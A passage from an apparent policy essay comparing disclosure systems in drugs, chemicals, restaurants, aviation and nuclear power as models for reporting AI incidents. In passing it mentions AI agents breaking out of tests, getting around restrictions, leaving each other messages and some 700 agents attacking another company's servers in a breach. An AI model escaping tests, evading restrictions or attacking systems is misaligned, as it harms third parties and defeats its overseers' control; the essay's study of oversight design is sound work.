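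The regulator knew about all these trials, but that did little to help doctors, who relied mainly on the journals. California's confidential incident reports could create the same problem for AI, because officials would be well informed while everyone else relied on a sample skewed toward favorable results.

If a drug company has to register a trial before it starts, outsiders can notice when the results never appear. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trials of an antidepressant in children, and the next year leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. A 2007 law required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The rules clarifying this requirement did not take effect until 2017, according to the FDA.

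Many sponsors still don't comply. On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack the required results or might not have passed a quality review. Sponsors had failed to meet the requirements for 29.6% of the trials covered, according to the agency's internal count (BioSpace, *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). The FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day (Clinical Leader, 2026), but its letters asked for voluntary compliance.

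Sponsors also publish results on a drug's effectiveness more readily than results on its safety. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, describes a study of trials that regulators had required after approving a drug. By the end of 2025, sponsors had published 88% of the completed trials, including 94% of the effectiveness trials and 75% of the safety trials. The transparency index found that AI developers similarly publish capability results much more readily than the results of risk tests.

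Still, registration has probably helped. In 2022 Turner and different colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs.

AI developers could copy this by publishing a short notice before each important safety test, stating what they planned to measure and what result would worry them. Outsiders could later count the missing results. The registry would have to be limited to a few major tests, because a team can run hundreds of small variations in an afternoon. Drug companies also have to run the trials in the first place, and Ezell and Bucknall consider a duty to test as one remedy for AI.

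### Chemicals: pollution figures for every factory

In 1984 poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Soon afterwards, another of the company's plants, in West Virginia, had a serious release. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) describes how Congress responded in 1986 by passing a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size that make or use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report how many pounds of it they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. In the first five years, the agency carried out over 3,200 inspections and fined 683 plants that had failed to report.

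Nobody had tracked these releases nationally before 1987, so some companies may have learned their own totals only when they had to report them. In 1988, when the first reports were due, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992.

Reporters and investors used the figures too. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution in the June 1989 release. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of the release. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions.

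Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, identified a flaw in the share-price studies, which treated each company's loss as separate evidence. All the figures came out on the same day, so other news could have moved many of the prices together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant loss for oil companies. Hamilton's result could still hold for other industries, but it is less certain than it looked.

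Companies reported that their chemical releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reported a fall of 54% between 1998 and 2023, although Borst (2025) notes in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* that releases rose by about 10% between 2021 and 2023.

Researchers disagree about how much of the reported decline was real. Currie and Schmieder cite an audit of plants with large changes, which found that changes in operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions. That suggests most of those cuts were real, though some plants may just have been producing less. But *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the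 large drops companies reported.

They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of measurements, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is close to

log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30% begin with 1 and only 5% with 9. Invented or carelessly estimated figures often break this pattern, known as Benford's law. The reports for lead and nitric acid broke it, which suggests that plants were not estimating these two chemicals accurately.

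The reporting threshold also distorts the figures. A plant that goes from using slightly more than the threshold to slightly less can stop reporting, so its pollution seems to have vanished. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. AI laws that apply above a set amount of computing power have the same weakness, since a company can drop out of the public record without its models becoming any safer.

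Even the real cuts did not all result from disclosure. Bui found that much of the improvement at oil refineries was a by-product of ordinary regulation of other air pollutants. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set targets for toxic releases. Bui concluded that if disclosure did work, it probably did so because state and local governments used the figures to write stricter rules.

The figures were more useful when states interpreted them. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states merely passed on the raw data, the total weight of releases fell but health risks hardly changed. This can happen because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. When states turned the data into reports and analysis, health risks fell significantly.

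In 2026, by contrast, the EPA updated a separate set of national data on air pollution but left out the usual estimates of cancer risk, Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit, had used such estimates to map 23 plants whose emissions raised the risk of cancer, and the map helped campaigners press for tighter limits. Residents can still look up the pollution but would need an expert to tell them how dangerous it is, much like someone reading raw test scores in a system card.

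### Restaurants: a grade in the window

Los Angeles County had scored restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to expose dirty kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that posting hygiene grades raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B, whereas inspection scores had made no difference to revenue before grades were posted. More lenient inspectors could also have explained the higher scores, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital records and found 20% fewer admissions for food-borne illness.

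This made Los Angeles the standard example of disclosure that works, including for Fung, Graham and Weil. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people had cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates it identified about whether to adopt them.

Ho and colleagues found a problem with that figure. In the years just before Los Angeles introduced grading, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly from contaminated eggs. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of southern California, they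 found almost the same apparent effect, even though no county there had changed its grading policy.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) showed that illness in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether grades in one county could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region at once, and the eggs are the simpler explanation for that fall.

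Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that restaurants and diners responded to the grades, but not that fewer people fell ill. Better scores alone are weak evidence of better hygiene. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and, according to a summary by the Transparency Policy Project (2015), found inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

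In cities within the county that were slow to adopt the rule, restaurants received the same card but could choose whether to display it. Their hygiene improved almost as much as where display was mandatory. This fits the theory of unraveling, because the card was official and easy to compare, so customers had reason to suspect a restaurant that didn't display one. Jin and Leslie caution that these restaurants may also have improved because they expected the rule to reach them soon. No AI developer receives an official, easily compared card like this.

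### Aviation: confidential reports and public investigations

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

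The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe in their own words what went wrong. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. By the mid-2020s, NASA had received around two million reports.

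The FAA will not fine someone or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if they did so unintentionally, reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes what it finds. It can demand evidence, and because it does not regulate airlines, it is free to criticise the FAA, which does. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to help, but their lawyers may not take part. A victim's lawyer cannot use the board's conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages, so the board can be blunt without deciding who has to pay.

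Flying became very safe under this system. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a large American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Better aircraft, training and warning equipment also contributed, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reports. NASA warns against using them to calculate how often something happens, because filing is voluntary.

Two disasters show the system's limits. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that planes and helicopters at that airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it. Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had left the software responsible out of the pilots' manuals, so a pilot could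 report that the nose had dipped, but only people at Boeing knew enough to suspect the cause. Much of what matters about AI is likewise known only to the people who build it.

### Nuclear power: confidential reviews by other operators

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut off cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos calling for clearer instructions, but the presidential commission on the accident found that the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

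The industry responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams of experienced staff, many from other plants, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. They grade the plant and write a report. The institute shows chief executives how their plants compare with the rest, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Federal regulators can read the reports, but the public cannot. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against a consumer group that had sought other safety reports the institute had voluntarily given the regulator.

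In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees explained that competitors cooperated like this because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against them all. Performance improved greatly. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times, and by around 2000 most had years with no such shutdown. But regulators also became much stricter after the accident, so the reviews can't account for all of the improvement.

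Peer pressure sometimes worked only after the regulator stepped in. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. A scathing letter from the institute then helped push out the company's top executives. Both the peer reviewers and the regulator missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining.

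### The choices behind each system

These systems differ in who sees the information, what form it takes, why people provide it, who checks it and who can act on it.

| System | Who sees the information | Form | Why people provide it | Who checks it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco documents | Everyone, decades late | Internal papers | Leaks, lawsuits and a settlement | Opposing lawyers and judges | States and courts |
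| Drug trials | The regulator in full, the public in summary | Mostly standard measures | Legal duty | The regulator | The regulator and doctors |
| Toxic releases | Everyone | Pounds of each chemical | Legal duty | Hardly anyone | Mostly state and local governments |
| Restaurant grades | Every customer | A letter | Legal duty | Inspectors | Diners and restaurants |
| Aviation near misses | NASA, then everyone without the names | Free text | Limited immunity | NASA's analysts | Airlines and the FAA |
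| Aviation accidents | Everyone | Full investigation | Legal duty | An independent board | The FAA and manufacturers |
| Nuclear reviews | Operators, their insurer and the regulator | Grades and free text | Pressure from the industry and its insurer | Staff from other plants | Chief executives |

### Should the information be public?

The best argument for publication is that outsiders use information in ways its keepers never planned. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's drug approval reviews to show that medical journals were misleading. State governments used a federal list of pollutants to write their own rules. Publication also protects people when the officials who hold the information don't act on it, as happened with the near misses in Washington. Third parties such as Hugging Face can't defend themselves against a danger that only the developer and a regulator know about.

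The argument for confidentiality is that people admit more when doing so won't hurt them. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a near miss, and nobody else can learn from it unless the pilot reports it. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so reports of them can help an industry fix problems before anyone dies. Confidential reports can also include details that would help an attacker or a competitor if published.

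The choice between confidential and public reporting depends partly on what share of near misses staff report and what share of the reported problems get fixed. Multiplying the two gives the share of all problems fixed. Suppose staff report 80% in a confidential system, where managers feel little pressure and fix 30% of what is reported. That system fixes 24% of all problems. If publicity cuts reporting to 40% but raises the share of reported problems fixed to 70%, the public system fixes 28%. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would favour confidentiality. Nobody has measured either share for AI.

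The case for publicity is stronger in AI because an agent that breaks out of a test usually leaves a log, so the company can often find out what happened even if nobody confesses. A law can require the company to search its logs and publish what it finds. Promises of confidentiality are more useful for learning things that logs don't record, such as why a manager ignored a warning.

NASA conceals who made a mistake but publishes what happened. In California, the state learns the details of AI incidents, but the public gets only an anonymised annual summary. NASA's approach protects people who report mistakes while letting others learn from them. It would be harder to copy in an industry with a handful of leading companies, because an account of 700 agents attacking another company's servers would identify the developer even without its name.

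### What should developers report, and who should check it?

Standard measures let readers see which companies are doing worse, which they can't do if every company only writes its own account. Free text can reveal problems that nobody expected. A form designed in early 2026, for example, would probably not have had a box for agents that leave each other messages in a software store. A sensible system for AI would need both, with perhaps a few compulsory figures, such as how often a model gets around a restriction, and room for staff to describe anything strange.

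The figures would soon need updating. The chemical inventory has a partial solution, because a 2020 law requires the EPA to add new PFAS, a large family of chemicals, each year. EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026) reports that the list included 206 PFAS by February. An AI law could similarly require a technical agency to revise the tests every year, without new legislation each time.

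Immunity could make reports more candid, but its limits matter. The aviation rule covers honest mistakes that people report promptly, but not crimes. An AI law could reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports an escaped agent, unless the company hid earlier warnings. Lawmakers could also copy the rule that keeps the accident board's conclusions out of damages cases. That might reassure developers who have seen California use OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Immunity from a regulator would not help engineers who fear losing their jobs, so employees would need separate protection.

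In the inventory's early years, Bui notes, quality surveys covered only about 50 plants, and the government found the figures extremely difficult to verify. AI developers' disclosures could also be hard to check, because METR and other outside investigators still need the developer's invitation, whereas restaurant inspectors can enter the kitchen. Peer review would be difficult too. American power companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be unlikely to want each other's engineers reading their training logs.

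Insurers and business customers can also act on what a company discloses, even if the public never sees it. The nuclear industry's insurer based its premiums on a confidential grade, which made the grade something a chief executive could not ignore. Insurers of AI developers could do something similar if they had a grade they trusted. Large business customers could also demand test results before giving an AI agent access to their systems.

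### What AI lacks

The older industries had more time to learn. An airliner can stay in service for 30 years, so a lesson from one crash protects passengers for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months. If they had a year to publish safety results, as drug companies do after a trial, many reports would describe models that hardly anyone still used. The lessons would also go out of date sooner, although some problems, such as weak monitoring, persist from one model to the next.

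AI also has no agreed unit for measuring danger. A pound of lead is the same at every factory, even if companies estimate it badly, but two AI companies can mean quite different things by "loss of control". And because there are only a few leading developers, researchers can't compare many similar cases to see whether a rule worked, the way Ho and colleagues compared California's counties.

The most serious difference is that the other industries usually changed after people had been hurt. Bhopal led to the chemical inventory, the TWA crash to the reporting system, and Three Mile Island to the peer reviews. If the worst harm from AI would be irreversible, nobody can wait for it to design the rules. A clean record is not very reassuring either. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same each year, ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about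 26%:

(1 − 0.26)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05

The chance of an accident probably changes with each generation of AI models, so the record proves even less. Developers therefore have to learn from near misses, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face breach. As with the valve at Davis-Besse, some people at OpenAI had seen the first signs, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.
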